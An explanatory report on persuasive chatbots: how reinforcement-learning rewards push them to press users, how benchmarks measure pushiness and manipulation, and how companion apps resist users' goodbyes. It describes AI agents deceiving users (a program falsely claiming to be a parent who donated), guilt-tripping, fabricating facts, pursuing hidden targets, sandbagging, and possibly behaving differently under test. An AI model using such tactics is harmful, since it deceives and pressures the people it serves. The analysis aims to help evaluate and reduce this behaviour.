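PPDPP, the planner by Deng and colleagues, uses a small model to pick a strategy and a large one to write the reply. *Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends it into TRIP, which first asks a language model what the user is thinking and is likely to do next. *Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents GAIA, which trains a persuader and a resister against each other. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) did no training and instead told GPT-4o to choose from a list of 31 strategies from psychology, behavioral economics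 and communication theory.

| System | What earns or loses reward | Simulated user | Cost to the user measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-Pro (Lei and colleagues) | +20 for the goal; −10 for quitting or failure; 100 × change in satisfaction | Topic preferences, with thresholds for going off topic and quitting | Satisfaction |
| PPDPP (Deng and colleagues) | A model judge's rating of the outcome, or the buyer's share of the price gap; −0.1 per unfinished turn | One language model playing a role | None in bargaining |
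| TRIP (Zhang and colleagues) | +1 for a donation, or the buyer's share; −1 for failure; −0.1 per turn | 40 personas in training and 300 in testing, with instructions to resist | None |
| GAIA (Wang and colleagues) | As for TRIP; in arguments about hate speech, the fall in hatefulness. The resister gets the negative | Resisters that learn alongside the persuader | None |
| 31 strategies (Nozue and colleagues) | No training reward; the main measure is the success rate | GPT-4o with personas and five levels of willingness to give | None, apart from annotators' remarks |

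The later rewards for bargaining and charity have no term for the user's satisfaction. The simulated users can also no longer leave. A PPDPP practice conversation ends when the system reaches its goal or the turns run out. In TRIP's charity task, it ends when the user agrees to donate or after ten rounds. TRIP's simulated users can resist by refusing outright without giving a reason, but the conversation continues.

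This makes pressing even more attractive than it was in the calculation about Dana. The agent could save 0.1 there by accepting her refusal, but here it loses 0.1 for each remaining turn whatever it says, so another request is worth making if it has any chance of success. The agent can avoid the penalty for long conversations only by getting agreement sooner, so the penalty gives it a reason to press, even though it looks like a protection for the user. A donation in the third round is worth 0.5 more than one in the eighth.

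The same kind of reward can be harmless when the goal belongs to the user. PPDPP also learned to give emotional support, and there the judge's scores ranged from −1 if the patient felt worse to +1 if the patient's problem was solved, so upsetting the patient lowered the system's reward.

### What the results show about pressure

PPDPP shows the effect of the bargaining reward most clearly, because Deng and colleagues tested the planner before and after reinforcement learning. Before it, the planner had only learned to imitate human bargainers. It reached a deal in 66.5% of conversations and had an average price score of 0.228, where 0 is the seller's target price and 1 is the buyer's. Reinforcement learning raised the average score to 0.338 but lowered the deal rate to 61.2%. Failed negotiations count as 0, so the average score for completed deals rose from about 0.34 to 0.55.

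Deng and colleagues expected the loss of deals, because a buyer who tries to maximize their own benefit makes the seller less willing to agree. These results show the seller's displeasure only through lost deals, so they don't capture sellers who gave in resentfully. Still, the planner's 11 moves are ordinary, such as asking a question or proposing a price, so what it learned is better described as hard bargaining than as misconduct.

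In its charity task, TRIP could choose from a wider range of tactics, including emotional appeals and personal stories. It persuaded 55% of the simulated users, compared with 32% for PPDPP. In one published example, the user says that donating is not their business and that other people are richer. The program asks how much they spend each day on extras like coffee. The user replies, "I have my own children to support." The program then says it is a parent too and has given $100.

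None of that is true of a program, and the system made the false claim in reply to a disclosure that the user offered as a reason to stop. Zhang and colleagues present the exchange as a success in tailoring strategies to the user. Their reward depends on whether the user agrees, so a false story scores the same as a true one that works equally well. They also tested the system with 20 crowdworkers, but used the same measures of success and speed, so they did not learn whether those people felt pressured.

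In GAIA, the persuader's gain is exactly the resister's loss. The persuader loses 0.1 for each turn, so the resister benefits from prolonging the conversation as well as from withholding agreement. A real person who has refused usually wants to leave. Training against opponents who gain by continuing to argue therefore prepares the persuader poorly for people whose refusal is final.

Training continues until neither side can gain much by changing its own policy, a state called an approximate Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues suggest that in a price negotiation this helps to find a nearly fair price. But an equilibrium can still be lopsided if one side has an advantage, as the persuader does in GAIA. Only the persuader gets a prompt for reasoning about the other party's emotions and next move, partly because persuaders usually have more information in real life.

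The results against "tough resisters" are narrower than the phrase suggests. GAIA succeeded in 49% of these conversations, compared with 44% for both PPDPP and TRIP. In every conversation, the program argued with a simulated person who had made a hateful claim, a case where many people would want it to persist. Wang and colleagues graded resisters by how accurately they predicted the strategies that annotators had labeled in human conversations. A tough resister was therefore good at choosing a humanlike next tactic, which has little to do with firmness, and may never have told the persuader to stop.

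The 31-strategy system shows that a goal and a list of tactics in a model's instructions can be enough to make it push, without any reward. Nozue and colleagues gave each simulated user a starting attitude to donating, from very keen to an explicit non-donor. GPT-4o persuaded 8% of the explicit non-donors with a simple prompt, 34% with the ten strategies from the PersuasionForGood dataset, and 50% with all 31 strategies and a description of each.

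That 50% probably overstates what would happen with people. Nozue and colleagues first told the simulated users to resist, but dropped the instruction because it made their replies repetitive. The same model also played both sides of the conversation. The list includes time pressure and scarcity, but the model rarely used a deadline. Nearly half of its messages were either emotional appeals or "foot in the door", which means asking for something small in order to ask for more later.

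Human annotators found the 31-strategy version more persuasive than the ten-strategy one in 72.5% of comparisons. When they marked its conversations down as unrealistic, the reason was often that the agent imposed suggestions without enough empathy or regard for the other person's point of view. These remarks, made while rating realism, are the closest the four later papers come to recording pressure on the user. Nozue and colleagues call the system's success with reluctant people a cause for concern, warn that emotional appeals and time pressure can cause anxiety, and want a person to approve messages in any real deployment. But their main measure still counts any agreement from a reluctant person as a success, however the system obtained it.

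### Can a better model of the user reduce pushing?

A system that knows more about the user might push less. It could detect irritation early, back off, and avoid repeating an appeal the user has already rejected. On this view, systems are pushy because they treat all users alike.

The I-Pro results support this. When Lei and colleagues removed the inputs for satisfaction and cooperation, satisfaction and goal completion both fell. A version with a single fixed goal weight also did worse than the full system. In one example, the version with a fixed weight of 0.54 chose a topic close to the goal even though the user was already very dissatisfied, and the user went off topic in the next turn. The full system lowered its weight to 0.07 in the second turn and had raised it to 0.55 by the fifteenth.

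An example in the GAIA paper suggests the same about aggressiveness. A rival system kept criticizing and questioning a simulated hate speaker, who became more defensive and more hateful. If simulated users react badly to attacks, training with them may discourage a system from attacking.

In each of these examples, the user's displeasure made the system's goal harder to reach, because the user went off topic or held their position more firmly. Modeling the user therefore protects people who react this way, but it can lead the system to push harder on people who don't. I-Pro's higher weight for tolerant users is an example of this. Outside a simulator, a user who seems tolerant might be a customer who stays polite because they need the agent to find their parcel.

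TRIP also shows that a system can use knowledge of the user to pursue its goal without becoming gentler. Adding the component that infers the user's thoughts raised success in the charity task from 51% to 55% and the buyer's share of the price gap from 0.388 to 0.410. The proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 69.9% to 68.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that modeling the seller closely to maximize the buyer's benefit may have made the seller less willing to deal. The one-point drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign in these figures that the system pressed less.

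Whether a user model reduces pressure therefore depends mainly on the reward used to train the system. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, describe a charity persuader that can consider the user's personality when choosing among 27 strategies. It earns reward as the user moves toward donating and loses some if the user changes their mind. This penalty discourages the system from pressing for a reluctant yes that the user will soon take back. But the system could also avoid the penalty by making it awkward to back out. A designer who uses such a penalty should check which behavior the system has learned, for example by giving users an easy way to withdraw after the conversation and counting how many do.

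## Testing a system against simulated users

Developers can use simulated users to learn how pushy a system is before any customer talks to it. They write scenarios in which the agent has a goal, give the simulated user reasons to refuse, let the two talk for several turns, grade each conversation, and check a sample of the grades against people's judgments. They can run thousands of conversations this way without upsetting anyone. But their choices at every step can make the system act pushier than it normally would, or hide how pushy it is.

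### Writing the scenarios

A scenario needs a goal for the agent, a background for the user, and the facts of the case. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called PersuSafety, which has 472 tasks with a harmful goal, such as selling a dubious retirement plan, and 100 with an ethically neutral one. A language model drafted the tasks, and people removed those that seemed artificial or implausible. Each task includes facts that only the agent sees, for example that the plan's projected returns are inflated. A grader can use these facts to catch false claims, such as the invented sponsor in the charity chat with Dana.

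Harmful tasks test whether a model refuses to take part, while neutral tasks test how it behaves on a job it has good reason to accept, which matters more for most sales and fundraising agents. Liu and colleagues found that doing well on one did not reliably predict doing well on the other. Of the eight models they tested, all now well out of date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at refusing harmful tasks, while Mistral-7B accepted most of them. But Claude relied heavily on unethical tactics in the tasks it did accept. The comparison between models is imperfect because each was graded only on the tasks it accepted, so Claude's grades come from a smaller and different set. The results on neutral tasks still support the finding. On a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), Claude scored 1.29 on these tasks for manipulative emotional appeals when it did not know the user's weak points and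 1.77 when it did.

The instructions make these scores harder to interpret. The published prompt gives the agent a "complete list of persuasion strategies" it can use, and the only strategies the paper defines are the 15 it counts as unethical. The prompt also tells the agent to consider the user's weaknesses when choosing a strategy. The scores therefore show how readily a model uses tactics that someone offers it, which is useful if an operator might write such a prompt, but they don't show that the model would use guilt or deception on its own. To find that out, a tester should give the agent only the instructions it will have in use.

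### Giving the simulated user reasons to refuse

Language models tend to agree to requests, so a simulated user needs a reason to refuse. Liu and colleagues left out requests for good causes, such as donations, because simulated users accept them so easily that the agent doesn't need any tactics. Real people are harder to convince. In the PersuasionForGood conversations, 46% of the people asked to donate gave nothing.

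*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated users more reasons and ways to resist. Each of its twelve phone buyers has a budget, a fear and a kind of argument that might win them over. Ravi, for instance, has 22,000 rupees, is afraid of wasting money, and becomes more receptive when he hears of an installment plan he can afford. Each buyer also has phrases that mean a firm no, and the conversation ends when one comes up, which is more realistic than keeping a user in the conversation after they refuse.

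The results of some tests depend on how easily the simulated user is told to give in. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios, from shopping advice to emotional support, with GPT-4o playing the user. The prompt tells GPT-4o that it has a 30–60% probability of wavering when the agent targets its weaknesses. Changing this to 5% would presumably make the simulated users much harder to manipulate without changing the agents.

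The choice of model also matters. In SmartSalesBench, the share of conversations ending in a sale ranged from 24% to 73%, depending on which of four small models generated the conversations. A high rate could mean a better seller or a buyer who is easier to persuade. Teja and colleagues suspected the second and rejected the model with the highest rate as unrealistic. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) similarly found that, in negotiations between AI agents, rewording a request gained the requester little, while the choice of model on the receiving end made a difference. It is therefore sensible to repeat a test with user models from two or three developers, because a change in the agents' ranking would show that the test is measuring the simulated users.

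Simulated users can also slip into the other party's role, which the field calls role inversion. For example, a simulated buyer may begin repeating the seller's arguments with approval. According to Teja and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, SalesLLM, cut the rate of role inversion from 17.4% to 8.8% by training its simulated customer on more than 8,000 conversations with crowdworkers. Teja and colleagues report their own rate for one model as 1.15% in one table and 7.03% in another, so it is unclear how well they solved the problem. A tester can catch the worst cases by reading only the user's lines in some transcripts.

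Even a simulated user who stays in character may not behave like a real person. Liu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both warn about this, and neither group compared its simulated users with real ones. Simulated tests are therefore much better evidence of what an agent will say than of how its words will affect people. If an agent writes "You are letting them go without" after a simulated Dana refuses, it did produce that sentence and could do so again, but whether she then gives in depends on the program playing her.

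### Letting the conversation continue after a refusal

In PersuSafety, the agent marks each request, and the simulated user replies with a marker for yes or no. The conversation ends when the user says yes or after 15 turns. Liu and colleagues set that limit because they found that most later turns were repetitive or irrelevant. The prompt allows the agent to repeat a request after it fails.

The test is thus designed to involve persistence but doesn't score it, since repeated asking is not one of the 15 tactics. The closest tactic, "pressure and coercion", covers direct pressure and threats, and a judge might not apply it to a polite fifth request. An agent could keep asking politely after each refusal until the turns ran out and still score 0 on every tactic. A short script could fix this by using the markers to count the requests that follow the first refusal.

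Counting the agent's requests after a refusal would not be enough by itself. In a published PersuSafety example, an agent selling retirement investments speaks of guaranteed high returns and of clients who doubled or tripled their money. It makes its only request at the end, and the user asks for more time. The count is zero, even though nearly everything the agent has said is misleading.

A test can find more pushiness if the simulated user has other business to finish after refusing. Dana refuses in her second message but still needs her address changed, which takes four more turns, so the agent has several chances to bring up money uninvited. If the user instead leaves at once, as in SmartSalesBench, a pushy agent has no chance to press, and its transcript looks the same as a respectful agent's. If the user stays only to go on discussing the offer, the agent has little else to talk about.

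The turn limit also changes the results. Teja and colleagues ran the same sales test with different limits, using the model they considered most stable. The model made a sale in 10.1% of conversations with a limit of five turns, 24.2% with ten and 22.9% with twenty. Judged by sales alone, persistence helps up to about the tenth turn. The benchmark also logs a sales pressure index, which might show how those extra sales affected the buyer, but the paper doesn't report it.

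Short tests can miss some tactics. *DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), is a set of 660 prompts that covers attempts to retain users, among other things, but a single prompt can't show what an agent does after the third refusal. In CogManip's four-turn conversations, vague or shifting definitions and agreement with the user's mistakes tend to come early, and fabricated facts and false authority in the middle. Emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent on the agent come mainly in the later turns. This order may partly reflect the definitions, since Yue and colleagues count withholding a solution for two or more turns in a row as a sign of fostered dependency. Still, a test that stopped after two turns would have missed much of the emotional pressure, and four turns may be too few to show how that pressure develops.

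A tester can find out when pressure begins by grading progressively longer portions of the same conversation. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) does this for persuasiveness, with a judge scoring the first turn, then the first two, and so on up to six. It also found that smaller models repeat themselves more in long conversations. Some repeated requests may therefore come from a weak model losing track of the conversation rather than from pushiness. That would need a different remedy, although the user has to refuse again either way.

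Comparison runs need the same chance to continue after a rejection as the runs being tested. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether AI agents could get other AI agents to approve proposals that broke a policy. In three review tasks, telling the proposing agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31.2 percentage points, telling it to persuade by 18.9, and telling it to coerce by 5.7. But runs without these instructions ended at the reviewer's first decision, while the others continued after a rejection. As Smith and colleagues point out, the increases therefore include the effect of giving the reviewer more chances to approve.

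In a fourth task, two agents negotiated a meeting time. The coercing agent was not allowed to concede, and its conversations stopped after eight turns by mistake, while the others could run to twelve. Its results therefore cannot be compared with those for persuasion and deception. An agent's instructions are also a poor guide to what it does. The persuading agents were told not to invent facts, but 57% of their conversations in the review tasks contained a false claim.

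### Changing the agent's instructions

The same scenarios can show how much an operator's instructions matter. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three models produce conversations under instructions to be helpful, to be persuasive, or to use a particular manipulative tactic such as guilt-tripping. Seven paid annotators found manipulation in 10% of the conversations where the model was told to be helpful, 75% where it was told only to be persuasive, and 84% where it was told to manipulate.

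A business that tells its agent to "be persuasive" might therefore get nearly the same behavior as if it had asked for manipulation. However, in this study one model wrote both the agent's lines and the user's. A model writing a scene about a persuasive chatbot may exaggerate, and its simulated user says whatever fits the scene. The comparison between instructions is more informative than the 75% figure itself, because the models wrote both sides under every instruction.

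Incentives and deadlines had less effect in PersuSafety than the paper's summary suggests. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o neutral tasks and added either a benefit for succeeding or situational pressure, such as a time limit or a penalty for poor performance. The table shows GPT-4o's average use of the 15 unethical tactics, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Simulated user | No added incentive | Benefit for succeeding | Situational pressure |
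|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally sensitive | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Conflict-averse | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gullible | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Anxious | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A benefit made almost no difference on average, and the score fell with anxious users. Situational pressure raised the average by about a fifth, mostly because of users who dislike conflict. These changes are small on a two-point scale, and the results are reported without margins of error. They are a reason to include deadlines and targets in a test, particularly if the real system will have them, but they are not strong evidence that deadlines make an agent behave worse.

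CogManip's prompt experiment found larger effects in one model. Yue and colleagues reran the scenarios on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 with two new kinds of instruction. One was to pursue a particular outcome, such as steering the user to an option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. The other was to give complete and objective information and respect the user's autonomy. The table shows how DeepSeek's score for each tactic, on a scale from 0 to 10, changed from the default.

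| Tactic | Told to steer the user | Told to respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Fostering dependency | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabricating facts | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Faking authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Feigned concessions ("feint and bait") | −0.23 | −0.39 |

The two emotional tactics changed as expected, and the instruction to respect autonomy had the larger effect. The other three tactics decreased with either instruction. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek manipulates without being told to.

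The default prompt doesn't support that interpretation. It introduces the model as "a dialogue-guiding AI", gives it a "Hidden KPI" (a private performance target), lists what it calls the user's vulnerabilities, and asks the model to plan how to reach the target. The paper doesn't print the default targets, so readers can't tell how strongly they push the model. But the experiment compares one hidden goal with other instructions, and has no condition in which the model simply answers the user. The drop of 1.41 may therefore come from replacing a manipulative instruction with a benign one. That is encouraging for a developer with a bad prompt, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of adding the benign instruction to a neutral prompt.

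With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted, although some individual tactics became more or less common. Yue and colleagues attribute this to stronger alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. This is plausible, but two models are too few to show it. A prompt that makes one model less pushy may have little effect on another, so a developer has to test the model that will be deployed.

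### What automatic scores measure

Reading every conversation is slow, so testers look for scores that a program can calculate. Deng and colleagues proposed several such scores for the human qualities that proactive agents should have, according to their 2024 paper.

- Smoothness is the similarity in meaning between the agent's reply and the message before it.
- Satisfaction is a language model's estimate of how satisfied the user is at each turn.
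- Threat and insult scores come from Perspective API, a tool that rates text for several kinds of offensive language. Two more of its ratings, for general toxicity and attacks on identity, stand in for moral integrity and respect for boundaries.

The experiment applied these scores to emotional support conversations, not to negotiation or sales. ChatGPT helped the user in 77% of cases, with an average satisfaction of 4.29. A system trained with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer, succeeded in 86% but had an average satisfaction of 3.92. Its threat score was also higher, at 0.025 against 0.011, though both are very low. These are different systems, so the training may not explain the whole gap. But the result shows why a tester shouldn't infer satisfaction from success, even when the agent's goal is to make the user feel better.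 The gap seems likely to be wider when the agent's goal is to take the user's money, but this experiment doesn't show how much wider.

The trained system also had a higher smoothness score (0.44 against 0.39), even though its satisfaction score was lower. Smoothness could be misleading as a measure of pushiness. When Dana writes "No, I don't want to donate", the reply "Would you consider donating a smaller amount?" is closer in meaning to her message than "Understood. What's your new address?", so a score based on similarity would probably be higher for the pushy reply.

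Toxicity scores have a different weakness, which is that they can miss manipulation in polite language. In one conversation from ChatbotManip, a user of meeting software says that their team usually manages okay. The agent tries to sell them the premium version by making them doubt their competence. It replies that without the upgrade, meetings can feel like a struggle, as if the user were not quite hitting their "stride as a leader". A few turns later the user agrees to upgrade.

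Figures in Deng and colleagues' paper suggest that this is a general problem. They ran Perspective API on several standard datasets. AntiScam, the dataset of attempted scams, had an average toxicity of 0.080, while two sets of transcripts from real counseling videos scored 0.122 and 0.151. The counseling scores are presumably higher because people in distress use strong language, which a competent fraudster avoids. A toxicity score is useful for catching insults, but a low score is no evidence that an agent leaves people free to refuse. Deng and colleagues consider judgments by people who interact with the system the most effective method, though hard to scale up and standardize.

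### Model judges and the people who check them

Most current tests use a model judge to grade the transcript against written definitions. The judge can recognize polite guilt-tripping, but its grades depend on what material it is given and how strict its instructions are. PersuSafety instructs its judge to avoid missing any unethical tactic. CogManip instructs its judge not to "give 0 lightly" and to count things as slight as one extra sentence of empathy if the agent planned it. CogManip's judge can identify what the agent planned because it also reads the agent's private reasoning, which the user never sees.

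CogManip's totals are hard to take at face value because its default prompt gives every agent a hidden goal and forbids the agent to mention it. Two of the three most frequent tactics, "tactical deception" and "strategic sandbagging", involve pursuing a preset goal while appearing to share the user's aims or to be neutral, so an agent that merely obeys the prompt is already close to a positive score. The differences between agents are more informative, since all 13 had the same prompt and the same judge.

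A judge's instructions should therefore ask for evidence, such as the exact sentence that justifies each grade, without encouraging the judge to find such evidence. Using a judge from a different developer than the agent's also helps. In PersuSafety, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the judge and one of the models tested. Its grades did not obviously favor its own responses, but a reader can't tell whether it detected its own tactics more or less readily than those of other models.

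The remaining step is to compare the judge with people. Liu and colleagues report that their judge was 92.6% accurate, but the doctoral students in computer science who checked it were reviewing grades it had already given. Accepting a reasonable-looking grade is easier than arriving at it independently. A high rate of agreement also means less when most grades are 0. On the neutral tasks, where GPT-4o's average was 0.24, at least 76% of the grades must have been 0, so a judge that always gave 0 would have matched at least 76% of them.

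Yue and colleagues used a stricter check and got a much weaker result. Fourteen people graded 1,680 conversations using the same definitions as the judge. After an adjustment for how harshly each person graded, the correlation between their totals and the judge's was 0.459, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The judge's grades therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in people's (0.459² ≈ 0.21). Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable because the *p*-value is tiny, but with 1,680 conversations even a weak correlation would have a tiny *p*-value. The *p*-value is evidence that the relationship isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the judge's grades match people's closely enough to rely on.

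In CogManip, GPT-4o judged how manipulative each conversation was and rated, from 0 to 1, how well the simulated user kept their independent judgment. More manipulative conversations went with less independence, at a correlation of −0.89. That correlation was calculated from 65 averages, one for each of the 13 models in each of five categories, and each average covers 200 conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual conversations, which often makes a correlation look much stronger. GPT-4o also played the simulated user, and it produced both ratings from the same transcript. A judge that rates a conversation as more manipulative will tend to rate the user as less independent. The correlation shows that the test is internally consistent, but it is weak evidence of how these tactics affect people.

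The individual tactics fit the claim less well than the total does. Emotional blackmail and fostered dependency were most strongly linked to low resistance, at −0.81 and −0.73. Tactical deception had no clear link, and strategic sandbagging was linked to slightly higher resistance, which is unexpected for a manipulation tactic.

People don't always agree with each other either. In ChatbotManip, agreement on whether a conversation was manipulative was fairly high, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For gaslighting, defined in the study as making someone doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the agent's, it was only 0.24. Yet annotators reported gaslighting in 56% of the persuasive conversations, more often than any other tactic. The finding that 75% were manipulative is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by tactic.

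Models show the same pattern. Contro and colleagues scored detectors with F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.91 for manipulation in general but only 0.46 to 0.64 for particular tactics. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports that, on another dataset, four ways of prompting a model all scored 0.16 or less at identifying denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalization. A tester can put some trust in a model's judgment that a conversation was manipulative, but should be much more cautious about its judgment of which tactics were used.

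For a new system, a reasonable check is to have at least two people grade a hundred or more conversations without seeing the judge's grades, including many in which the judge flagged no tactics. The tester can then report how well the judge agrees with the people on each tactic, alongside how well the people agree with each other. If the people can't agree on a tactic, its definition needs work before their grades can be used to assess the judge.

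### How many conversations, and what to count

Rarer behaviors take more simulated conversations to detect. Teja and colleagues found that sales rates settled after about 150 to 230 conversations per model. That is enough to measure a behavior that occurs in a quarter of conversations, but not a threat that appears in one of every 200. If a behavior doesn't occur in *n* independent conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. So 300 conversations without the behavior rule out a rate much above 1%. For Altur, with 2.5 million debt calls a month, 1% would be 25,000 calls. Repeating one scenario 300 times is less informative than running 300 different ones because the repeated runs will resemble each other.

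Comparing two versions of a system takes large samples. Smith and colleagues ran each scenario about 100 times under each instruction, and for a given pair of models they could reliably detect only differences of around 13 to 25 percentage points or more. They also did not control for agents recognizing that they were in a test. An agent that recognizes a test might behave better than it would with customers, or more recklessly because nothing seems to be at stake.

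The number of times an agent repeats a request after a clear refusal is the most direct measure of pushiness, and the most neglected. The tester counts these repeats in each conversation that contains a refusal. Suppose that in ten such conversations with a simulated user, the agent never asks again in eight, asks once more in one, and asks five more times in another. The average is only 0.6, even though the agent kept asking in one conversation out of five. It is best to report the average, the share of conversations with any repeated request, and the highest count. If conversations differ in length, dividing each count by the number of turns the agent had left after the refusal makes them comparable.

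Two other studies suggest measures that most persuasion tests leave out. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) separates solicited from unsolicited product recommendations in 630 simulated conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which examined replies from real apps, has a category for ignoring the user's intent to leave.

The following checklist combines these measures. Goal completion stays on it, because an agent that never asks for anything would pass every other test.

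| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | Share of conversations in which the user clearly agrees; a polite "okay" doesn't count | How the agent got the agreement |
| Requests after a refusal | Count requests for the same goal after the first clear no | Tricks and threats before the refusal |
| Delay in letting the user go | Count the agent's turns between "I want to stop" and its compliance | Users who give up without saying so |
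| False claims | Compare each factual claim with the scenario's private facts | Claims that the facts neither support nor contradict |
| Guilt, threats, belittling and false urgency | A model judge quotes the sentence for each; people check a sample blind | Tactics outside the definitions |
| Unsolicited offers | Count offers made before the user has shown any interest | Pressure after the user has asked about a product |
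| The user's own business | Check whether the user got what they came for, and in how many turns | Annoyance along the way |
| Insults and toxicity | Run an automatic score on the agent's messages only | Polite pressure |
| Change over the conversation | Grade after each turn | Pressure that starts after the turn limit |
| Effect of instructions | Repeat with a neutral prompt, the real prompt, and a sales target or deadline | Instructions that nobody thought to try |
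| Effect of the simulated user | Repeat with other models as the user, and with both firm and vulnerable users | Ways in which all simulated users differ from people |

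## What happens when real people are pressed

Pressure from a chatbot can keep people in a conversation for a short time. In one experiment, people who had said goodbye stayed up to about 80 seconds longer when the program tried to keep them. But the more forceful attempts angered some of them, and people who read the same messages in another experiment were more inclined to stop using the app. It is less clear that a machine can pressure people into paying money. In a large field experiment on debt collection, a machine that pressed borrowers to pay collected less than human callers did.

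### Reactance

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they become motivated to restore it. He called this reactance. It can lead people to do the opposite of what they're told and to get angry with whoever is telling them. The theory predicts a stronger reaction when the threat is more severe and when people can see that someone is trying to persuade them. An agent that presses harder after a refusal meets both conditions, so it may make agreement less likely.

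Machines can provoke reactance too. *The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010) reported that threatening robots cause it, especially when the robot's goals conflict with the person's. The same researchers later ran an online experiment in which people read advice on saving energy with a washing machine, either as text alone, with a still picture of a robotic agent, or with a short film of the robot. The picture and the film both produced more reactance than the text alone. Controlling language, which tells people what they must do instead of what they could do, also increased it.

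Giving a sales agent a face may therefore make its pressure more irritating. But the participants were reading advice about laundry, which they could easily ignore, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone refuses and the agent asks again.

### Why a goodbye counts as a refusal

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people keep talking. A user who writes "I'm going to head off now" is clearly refusing to continue a conversation that the company may profit from prolonging.

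Goodbyes between friends often take several turns, and "Leaving already?" can be affectionate. A companion that answers "See you tomorrow" is only being polite. But a reply that tries to change the user's mind puts pressure on someone who has already refused to keep talking, even if it sounds warm.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues searched real conversations for 60 common farewell phrases. Users said one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 12% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share passed half in the longest conversations. An app that responds to goodbyes with pressure will therefore pressure its most engaged users most often.

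### What six companion apps reply

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges of small talk, GPT-4o sent a farewell chosen at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

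| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses permission to go | 13.4% |
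| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. At least one tactic appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and with all six apps the figure is 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but a program wrote the user's messages. The apps' replies were real and came after only four exchanges, so these apps try to keep someone from leaving even before a relationship has formed.

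Why they do it is less clear. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been possessive by design. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave. It belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time, which fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but a single app can't establish that. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

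General-purpose chatbots can keep people talking in milder ways. ChatGPT has a pop-up that suggests a break after a long session, according to *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. The option to keep chatting is a large black button. The other option is a line of small text reading "This was helpful", with nothing to show that it is the way to stop.

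### How long people stayed, and why

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. The 1,161 participants each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. They then saw a notice that their required time was over and had to send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative message modeled on the apps' replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know they would be paid for the extra time.

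The table shows the average results. The column on negative reactions comes from a sample of 250 people who wrote at least one more message. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, that used a plainer neutral reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Negative reactions | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | – | 46 |
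| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 4% | 43 |
| "\*Grabs you by the arm\* … 'No, you're not going'" | 63 | 1.59 | 33% | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 11% | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 6% | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 21% | 70 |

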